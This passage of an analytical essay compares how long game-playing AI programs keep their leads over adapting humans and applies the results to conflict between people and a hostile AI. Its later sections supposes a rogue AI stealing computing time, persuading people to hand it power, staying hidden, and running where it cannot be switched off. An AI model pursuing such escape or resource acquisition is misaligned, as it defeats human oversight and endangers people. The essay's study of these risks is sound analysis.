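This repair added about 15 Elo points in games against older versions of Sharp. Better judgement of which pieces to place near which opposing pieces added nearly 80, and Sharp gained about 400 overall in the year before the 2015 match. Those tests probably understate the repair's value, because older versions of Sharp didn't set such traps on purpose. Still, general strength seems to have mattered more than fixing one weakness, as it did in chess.

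Sharp won the 2015 match 7–2. If the two sides were equally strong, the program would do at least that well about 9% of the time, and Wu thought the result probably required some luck. He called Sharp competitive with or favoured against the top players, but not yet clearly dominant. Harvard's engineering school reports that, after the match, he thought players were still learning and refining their strategy.

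The organisers closed the Arimaa challenge once Sharp had won. Nobody held a second match after giving the human defenders a year to study Sharp, so it is unknown whether people would have regained the lead. Arimaa does show that a huge number of possible moves can delay computers without stopping them, and that the side improving faster can overturn a lead that had lasted 11 years.

### Does updating explain more than the game does?

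Developers kept changing two of the nine programs, Libratus and the Leela odds bots, while people were learning to beat them. Both kept their lead, and the three programs that lost theirs were all among the seven that stayed fixed or nearly so. This is weak evidence that updating helps, because even if it made no difference, all three would fall among those seven 42% of the time.

Some features of the games predict slightly better by this measure. None of the three poker programs lost its lead, and neither did any of the three programs whose games offer fewer than a hundred choices. Each pattern would occur by chance 24% of the time. With this many columns to choose from, finding a pattern that strong by chance is unsurprising.

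Comparing versions of one program gives better evidence that updating helps, because the game stays the same. OpenAI fixed its one-on-one bot's weakness to early magic wands, and loop training made the original cyclic attack on KataGo largely ineffective.

Updates protect a program only while its opponents have to face the latest version. KataGo's developers have improved it for years, but anyone can still download one version and spend months attacking it. Libratus's opponents had no copy to practice against, and if a bet size worked, Libratus might have a new reply to it by the next morning.

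*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) directly compares fixed and adaptive opponents in repeated rock-paper-scissors. It reanalyses an experiment that Brockbank and Vul published in 2024, in which 411 people played 300-round games against 15 simple bots. For the new study, four language models played the same bots, with 20 games for each pairing.

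Seven of the bots followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats the opponent's previous one. The other eight tracked the opponent's habits and played to beat the move they expected next. For example, if a player usually switched from rock to paper, such a bot would play scissors in the round after the player chose rock.

People learned to beat most of the fixed bots. The stronger language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, did so sooner, but people eventually reached a similar win rate. Random play wins a third of rounds. Against the two hardest adaptive bots, people and GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model, won less than that. The three stronger models won slightly more than a third, so the bots were not exploiting those models.

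A win earned 3 points and a loss took away only 1, so people could win fewer than a third of their rounds and still finish with a positive score. They could also have protected themselves completely by choosing at random, but people find it hard to stop following patterns.

To explain the difference, the researchers fitted short computer programs to each player's choices. The best simple program for people tracked only how often the opponent had played each move. The one for GPT 5.1 predicted the opponent's next move from its previous two. These programs describe behaviour and may not match how people or models decide. The study tested models from 2025, and all of its authors worked for Google, which makes the Gemini models.

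The experiment supports the idea that adaptive opponents are harder to exploit, but it has limits as a comparison. The participants were not experts, and they were told that the bots' strategies were fixed. In a sense this was true even of the adaptive bots, because their learning rule never changed. Someone who worked out the rule could have deliberately formed a habit, then played the move that beat the bot's reply to it. None of the programs fitted to people or models accounted for an opponent that was tracking them in return.

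### How weak the inference is

Nine cases are too few to separate nine or ten possible causes, especially when the same features often appear together. The fast-paced games all have hidden information and are played by programs that don't search, while the board games without hidden information all lack chance and are played by programs that do. To separate these features, researchers would need unusual combinations, such as a Dota 2 program with deep search or a dice game with no hidden information.

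The judgments about which leads held are also uncertain. OpenAI Five's lead counts as broken because one team had a winning streak against it, although the program beat almost everyone else. If its lead counts as held, only two leads broke, and the argument for updating is even weaker.

The label "held" is even less certain, because developers usually decided when a trial ended, and some leads might not have survived another month of play. OpenAI Five's public trial lasted four days, and Libratus's match lasted 20. DeepMind retired AlphaGo after it beat Ke Jie, and the Arimaa organisers stopped after the first human defeat.

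Longer access would not have settled every case, either, because people used KataGo for about three years without learning to win with loops.

### The prediction that survives

One prediction fits all nine cases. If a program learned by self-play, has no tight proven limit on its exploitability and never changes, then opponents who can practise against it indefinitely, with the help of trained attackers, will eventually beat it more often than they lose. Wherever the program's lead held, the program had such a limit or kept changing, or nobody is known to have made a serious attempt to beat it with a trained attacker.

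That also makes the prediction too easy to defend, because its supporters can always say that a stronger attack would have beaten a surviving program. A fair test would set the effort in advance. Researchers could freeze one version of a leading self-taught chess engine, such as Leela, and use as much computing power to attack it as its developers used to train it. They could then publish every weakness they found and pay strong players to spend a year trying to exploit them, at equal material and normal time limits. If neither the attackers nor the players could win more games than they lost, the prediction would be wrong.

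The Generals.io agent would be a much cheaper target, because it took so little computing power to train.

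## What do these records imply for an advantage in open-ended conflict?

The game records support two opposite arguments about conflicts without fixed rules, such as a war or a struggle between people and a hostile AI system. One is that opponents adapt, so the cleverer side's advantage is limited. The other is that decades of study did not keep human chess players from losing to programs, so a side that is far enough ahead will win whatever its opponents learn. Which argument holds depends mostly on whether each side can survive a defeat and how much it controls at the start.

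### Why adaptation might cap the advantage

The first argument has four premises:

1. Opponents respond to whatever is beating them.
2. The more a side wins, the more opponents it makes.
3. Extra intelligence helps less as plans reach further into the future.
4. The less intelligent side can use intelligent tools.

If all four are true, the stronger side's advantage stops growing at some point, perhaps before it becomes decisive.

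The military strategist Edward Luttwak makes the best case for the first two premises in *Strategy* (2002), a talk about his book of the same name. He contrasts war with business. A company with a good product can usually keep expanding, but an army that keeps repeating a winning formula eventually passes what he calls the culminating point of success, after which further victories weaken it. Its defeated enemies find new supporters, and neutral countries begin to fear that they will be next. He says that Hitler's army won almost every battle, but that no amount of tactical skill could make up for fighting Russia and the United States with Italy and Bulgaria as allies.

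An opponent's response can also turn a good choice into a bad one. Reason's *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of Luttwak's book, describes a general choosing between a wide, paved road and a narrow, rocky one. The paved road is better only if the enemy hasn't anticipated that choice and prepared to defend the road. As in poker, the general may do best to choose partly at random.

The third premise comes from the computer scientists Barak and Edelman. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, they accept that AI will surpass people in engineering, hacking and parts of science. But they think large societies resemble the weather, in that beyond a certain point even the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. If a forecast's errors double every two days, for example, each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the starting measurements extends the forecast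 by only about 6.6 days. They conclude that AI would have a much bigger advantage over people as an engineer than as a chief executive, whose strategy may take years to succeed or fail.

Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a large organisation, its leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. This is weak evidence about machines, because every score falls within the human range and many things besides ability affect who gets to run a company.

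Chess illustrates the fourth premise. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The review points out that a person facing a chess program can run a copy of it, play the moves it recommends, and have about an even chance.

Katja Grace's essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, published by AI Impacts, makes a similar point about existential risk (x-risk), the danger of human extinction or something comparably bad. A powerful AI system would face people using the best AI tools of its time, which would narrow the gap between them. If advantages in intelligence turn out to be limited, Grace expects corporate strategies to settle into a new balance after a few rounds of attack and defence.

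### Why a large gap might win anyway

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. The weaker side can adapt only as fast as it can work out what is happening.
2. If the gap is large enough, that side loses before it has learned enough.
3. In chess, people had decades of study and copies of the engines, and still fell further behind.
4. Skill matters enough in real conflicts for the same thing to happen there.

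*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a fable by Yudkowsky, argues that being the best player you know is weak evidence of how much better it is possible to be. In the fable, a town chess player called Mr. Humman doubts that anyone could be far better than he is. A visitor, Mr. Assi, then beats everyone he plays in the town.

Grace accepts part of this. She uses "headroom" for the amount by which a machine could outperform people at a task. Tic-tac-toe has none, because a careful person already plays it perfectly. But she thinks competitive tasks probably have a lot, because being slightly better than the opponent continues to help.

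Her doubts mostly concern AI systems that are only somewhat more capable than a person. Even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the century's most brilliant mathematicians, the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years. But she also says that AI systems with the combined ability of a million present-day civilisations could probably take over the world. The two arguments therefore differ mainly in how large a gap in ability would have to be to be decisive, and how soon it might open up.

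Luttwak's theory also allows for a decisive advantage. He describes surprise as a state in which the other side is not reacting, so the usual difficulties of conflict are suspended. A much faster side might keep its opponents in that state. He also says it takes an "enormous, cold, calculating intellect" to stop at the culminating point, so a more intelligent side might judge when to stop better than Napoleon did. Warbird Forum's *The paradoxical logic of strategy* quotes his book as saying that a course of action tends to turn into its opposite unless something outweighs that tendency, so he is describing a strong tendency that can have exceptions.

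Adaptation can also come too late. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler, Atahualpa, with 168 men. Inca forces later learned to trap Spanish horsemen in narrow valleys, but by then the Spanish held the capital and had thousands of local allies. The Spanish won because they had steel and horses and arrived when civil war had already weakened the empire, not because they were more intelligent.

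### The replies

A reader commenting on Barak and Edelman's essay says that an AI system needs only one long-term strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none does. Another commenter doubts that science is as short-term as they suggest. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, but nobody knew whether his approach would work until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Many companies, however, concentrate on the next quarter.

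A more serious problem for the third premise is that a side may not need to see far ahead. If it makes slightly better decisions every week, it can build a large lead without predicting the following year. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be best at this kind of short-term work. They answer that people would have short-term AI too, so their argument depends heavily on the fourth premise.

That premise holds only if people have a good enough system, can trust it, and can act on its advice in time. In chess, someone relying on an engine rated 200 points below the opponent's would score about 24%, compared with 50% if the engines were equally rated. Understanding AI expects rival companies to match any new system within a few months. That delay might not matter in a slow political struggle but could decide the outcome of a fast attack on computer networks.

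Grace concedes that when events move quickly, an AI system acting for itself would have an advantage over a person consulting a tool. She thinks the delay from consulting a tool matters much less for large, one-off decisions. She also notes that people may hesitate to use an AI system whose aims they can't check, which would slow a hostile system's rise but also make people slower to use AI in their own defence.

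If people do rely on copies, the contest is between programs, and human adaptation contributes little. Barak and Edelman note in a footnote that there seems to have been no major tournament for human-engine teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human partner was no longer needed. The fourth premise may therefore be a good reason to expect a balance of power between AI systems, but a weaker reason to expect people to stay in charge of their side.

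Understanding AI objects to the chess analogy because both chess players can see the whole board and the rules are simple enough to calculate many moves ahead. But hidden information gives humans little protection, since programs also lead in poker and Generals.io, where players can't see much of the information. The review also objects that chess players start with equal forces, which is a stronger argument.

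A program can also keep its lead when people notice something it misses. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives the example of a drawn fortress that Stockfish scores as winning. As the title suggests, the engine need not lose many games because of a blind spot like this.

### What exactly is capped?

An advantage can be capped in one engagement without being capped over a whole conflict. Let s be the stronger side's chance of winning one engagement. If luck alone decides a fraction c of engagements, and each side wins half of those, then s cannot exceed

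1 − c/2.

If luck decides 40% of engagements, even a perfect player wins only 80%. Greater intelligence can raise that figure only by reducing the role of luck.

Adaptation caps the advantage if s stops rising, or starts to fall, as the opponent gains experience. Suppose the stronger side starts g rating points ahead and gains b points a year, while the weaker side gains a points a year. After t years the lead is

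g + (b − a)t.

A program's lead shrinks only if its human opponents improve faster than it does. Human chess players have improved, but engines have improved faster. This comparison leaves out exploits, which can suddenly overturn a large lead, as the cyclic attack on the Go program KataGo did.

The amount available to win can also limit the advantage. Grace points out that a machine could beat people in a zero-sum contest without gaining more from it than people did. Most trials might end the same way even if both sides had superhuman lawyers.

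If engagements are independent and the side that wins most of them wins the conflict, a small advantage in each can become a large one overall. A 55% chance of winning each engagement, equivalent to a lead of about 35 Elo points, has this effect:

| Engagements | Chance of winning most of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

The calculation adds the probabilities of every result with a majority, which for 101 engagements means 51 or more wins. The expected number of wins is 55.55 and the standard deviation is about 5. Since 51 wins is about one standard deviation below the expected number, the probability of winning at least that many is about 84%.

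Adaptation can quickly undo the stronger side's advantage. A side with a 55% chance of winning each of 101 engagements has an 84% chance of winning a majority. If the weaker side learns enough from the first 51 to make the remaining 50 even, that chance falls to about 69%. If the weaker side becomes the 55% favourite in those 50, it falls to about half.

The engagements may not be independent, either. If the same hidden weakness or new weapon decides all of them, fighting 101 times is little different from fighting once, and the chance stays at 55%.

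A side that can't survive a single loss faces a much harder problem. If it wins each engagement 99% of the time, its chance of getting through 100 of them is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

If a system has a 99% chance of winning each engagement and a single loss eliminates it, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 engagements. Its chance of survival drops below half after 69. To have a 90% chance of surviving all 100, it would need to win each one about 99.9% of the time. If its opponents learn enough halfway through to double their chance of winning each engagement from 1% to 2%, its chance of surviving all 100 falls from 37% to 22%.

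Which side is in that position depends on the conflict. It could be a hostile program that people would shut down as soon as they discovered it, or humanity, if one defeat meant extinction. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

So a superior side that can survive defeats does not need a very large advantage, but one that must never lose may still be likely to fail even with an enormous advantage.

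### What games leave out

Games differ from open-ended conflicts in several ways that affect these calculations. The last column of the table shows which side each difference helps in the game, compared with a real conflict.

| Feature | In most games | In open-ended conflict | Helped by the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries | Losing costs little | One defeat may be final | Mostly the weaker side |
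| The target | Often frozen | Can change at any time | The weaker side |
| Starting forces | Equal | Often very unequal | Whoever would start with less outside the game |
| Rules | Fixed | Either side can break them | Unclear |
| Allies | None in two-player games | Either side can recruit them | Usually the program |
| New weapons | None | Either side can invent them | Unclear |
| Switching the program off | Forbidden | May be possible | The program |

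People could adapt largely because they could lose a game and try again without harm. The visitors who beat OpenAI's one-on-one bot could lose repeatedly while they experimented. In a war, an army loses lives or equipment with each failed experiment, and it may not last long enough to try a second.

But programs rely on retries even more. Barak and Edelman point out that a chess program can return to an earlier position during training and try a different move, while nobody can reset the real world. They argue that learning plans by trial and error becomes exponentially harder as the plans get longer. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.6% of random 100-step plans avoid every dead end (0.95^100), so the learner rarely sees a success.

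That part of their argument is dated. They wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and developers have since used trial-and-error training on much longer tasks. Developers can also replace some real attempts with simulations if the simulations are accurate enough. The adversary that learned to beat KataGo needed about a million games. That many games are easy to run in Go, where a simulated game is as good as a real one, but nobody can simulate a war or an election nearly as well.

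Testing against a program that never changes also makes adaptation look easier than it would be in a conflict, where an army or a hostile program would try to fix a weakness after its first defeat. The side that fixes its weaknesses faster has the advantage, and it may not be the more intelligent side. For example, a large organisation may take years to change a procedure that a junior member could have corrected in a day.

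Fixed rules make it easier for a self-trained program to prepare, because every practice game resembles the real one. Luttwak says that business takes place within the law, while war is about breaking the rules. People could cut a program's power or refuse to fight where it is strong. But a more intelligent side might also be better at finding rules to break, so it is hard to say which side would gain more from a conflict without rules.

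The same goes for new weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligent system would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. Understanding AI replies that living things are too complex to predict without experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is. If so, people would have more time to notice what the system was doing and respond.

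Some fields also leave little room for surprise. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that people understand the physics of energy production so well that they would probably have at least considered anything a superintelligence built in that field. That would help defenders prepare, although they can't always stop a weapon they know is possible.

Luttwak's example of a perfect anti-tank weapon shows another kind of limit. If nothing could protect a tank against it, armies would stop using tanks, and the weapon would have no targets. Chess players can't respond to a stronger opponent by removing their vulnerable pieces or moving to a different board.

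Allies may do more to limit a strong side than anything the original opponent learns. Two armies that each lose to a third might beat it together, even if neither has improved. But a hostile AI system could also seek allies, including people who would gain from its success. Grace sees a risk that AI systems would persuade people to hand them power. So whether alliances limit the stronger side depends on which side other people and AI systems see as the greater threat.

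The two differences that probably matter most are how much damage a loss does and who controls essential resources, because both affect whether the weaker side gets time to adapt. If people control the electricity, computers and factories that a program needs, they can make many mistakes and still stop it. If the program can keep running somewhere they can't reach, they lose their simplest defence, which is switching it off, and the conflict starts to resemble a game.

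### What odds games add about starting with less

Understanding AI argues that a small difference in intelligence can be decisive in chess because both sides start with equal resources, whereas a rogue AI system would start at a huge disadvantage to governments and large companies. The review notes that the brilliant physicists of the Manhattan Project needed the government's resources to build a bomb and did not end up in charge of the country.

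Odds games test how much skill can make up for having fewer resources. Leela can start without a rook and still win most blitz games against top grandmasters, but in slow games a knight is roughly a fair handicap against an ordinary grandmaster.

The handicaps are smaller than they sound. By the usual values, a chess army apart from its king is worth 39 points:

8 pawns + 2 knights + 2 bishops + 2 rooks + 1 queen = 8 + 6 + 6 + 10 + 9 = 39.

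A rook is 5 of those points, or 13%, and a queen is 23%, so even at queen odds the bot starts with more than three-quarters of its material. An AI system on a few rented computers might begin with less than a thousandth of the resources available to the governments opposing it, and no odds match tests a disadvantage nearly that large.

One-for-one losses would help a government with more resources, just as even exchanges help the player with more pieces. A system that started with fewer resources would need to avoid such losses or acquire resources without fighting.

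The chess comparison is least useful when it comes to acquiring resources. Apart from promoting pawns, a chess player can't add to their army during the game, but a capable AI system might earn money, steal computing time or persuade people to help it. Understanding AI's point about starting resources is therefore strongest at the beginning of a conflict, or before anyone knows there is one. If people notice early, the system has to fight while it is weak, but otherwise it may already have as many resources as they do.

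### Tests closer to combat

In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters in close combat. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced US Air Force F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, 5–0.

The pilot changed his tactics in the fifth round and lasted longer, but the program still shot him down. This is a small sign of adaptation after only four defeats, but it isn't enough to tell whether he would have started winning after another 50 fights, or whether the program would have beaten the new tactics just as easily once he repeated them. Like AlphaStar's 5–0 win over MaNa, the match was too short to show how large the program's advantage was.

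The conditions also favoured the program. Both aircraft had only guns, and the program was given its opponent's exact position, which real sensors can't guarantee. It often fired during head-on passes, a tactic US pilots avoid in training because of the risk of a collision. For a real aircraft, that risk would add up over repeated passes. If each pass had a 1% chance of destroying the aircraft, it would have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 passes.

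DARPA later moved to real aircraft. In 2023 an AI flying a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board, practised dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA announced the flights the following year but did not say who had won, so they add little evidence about adaptation.

Cyber tests come closer to open-ended conflict because attackers and defenders can both change their software. In DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, programs found flaws in one another's software and patched their own without human help. The winner, Mayhem, then entered the capture-the-flag final at the DEF CON hacking conference, where it finished last against 14 human teams that could attack and defend throughout. The result is weak evidence about current AI, which is far more capable.

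In August 2025 the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested newer systems on finding and repairing flaws in widely used software. Of the flaws that the organisers had planted, the finalists together found 54 and patched 43. No live attackers took part, so the contest did not test whether an opponent could get round the repairs.

Tests of AI agents as attackers usually have the agent try to break into a fixed program or network while nobody watches for intrusions, changes passwords or disconnects machines. A high score shows that the agent can attack a passive target. Active defenders might stop it after its first mistake, or it might finish before they noticed.

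To measure adaptation, researchers would need to run the same attackers and defenders against each other for weeks, let both sides make repairs, and publish weekly success rates. They should also vary what happens after a loss, because an attacker that can start again after every detection needs to succeed only once, while one that loses all its access when detected has to stay hidden at every step.
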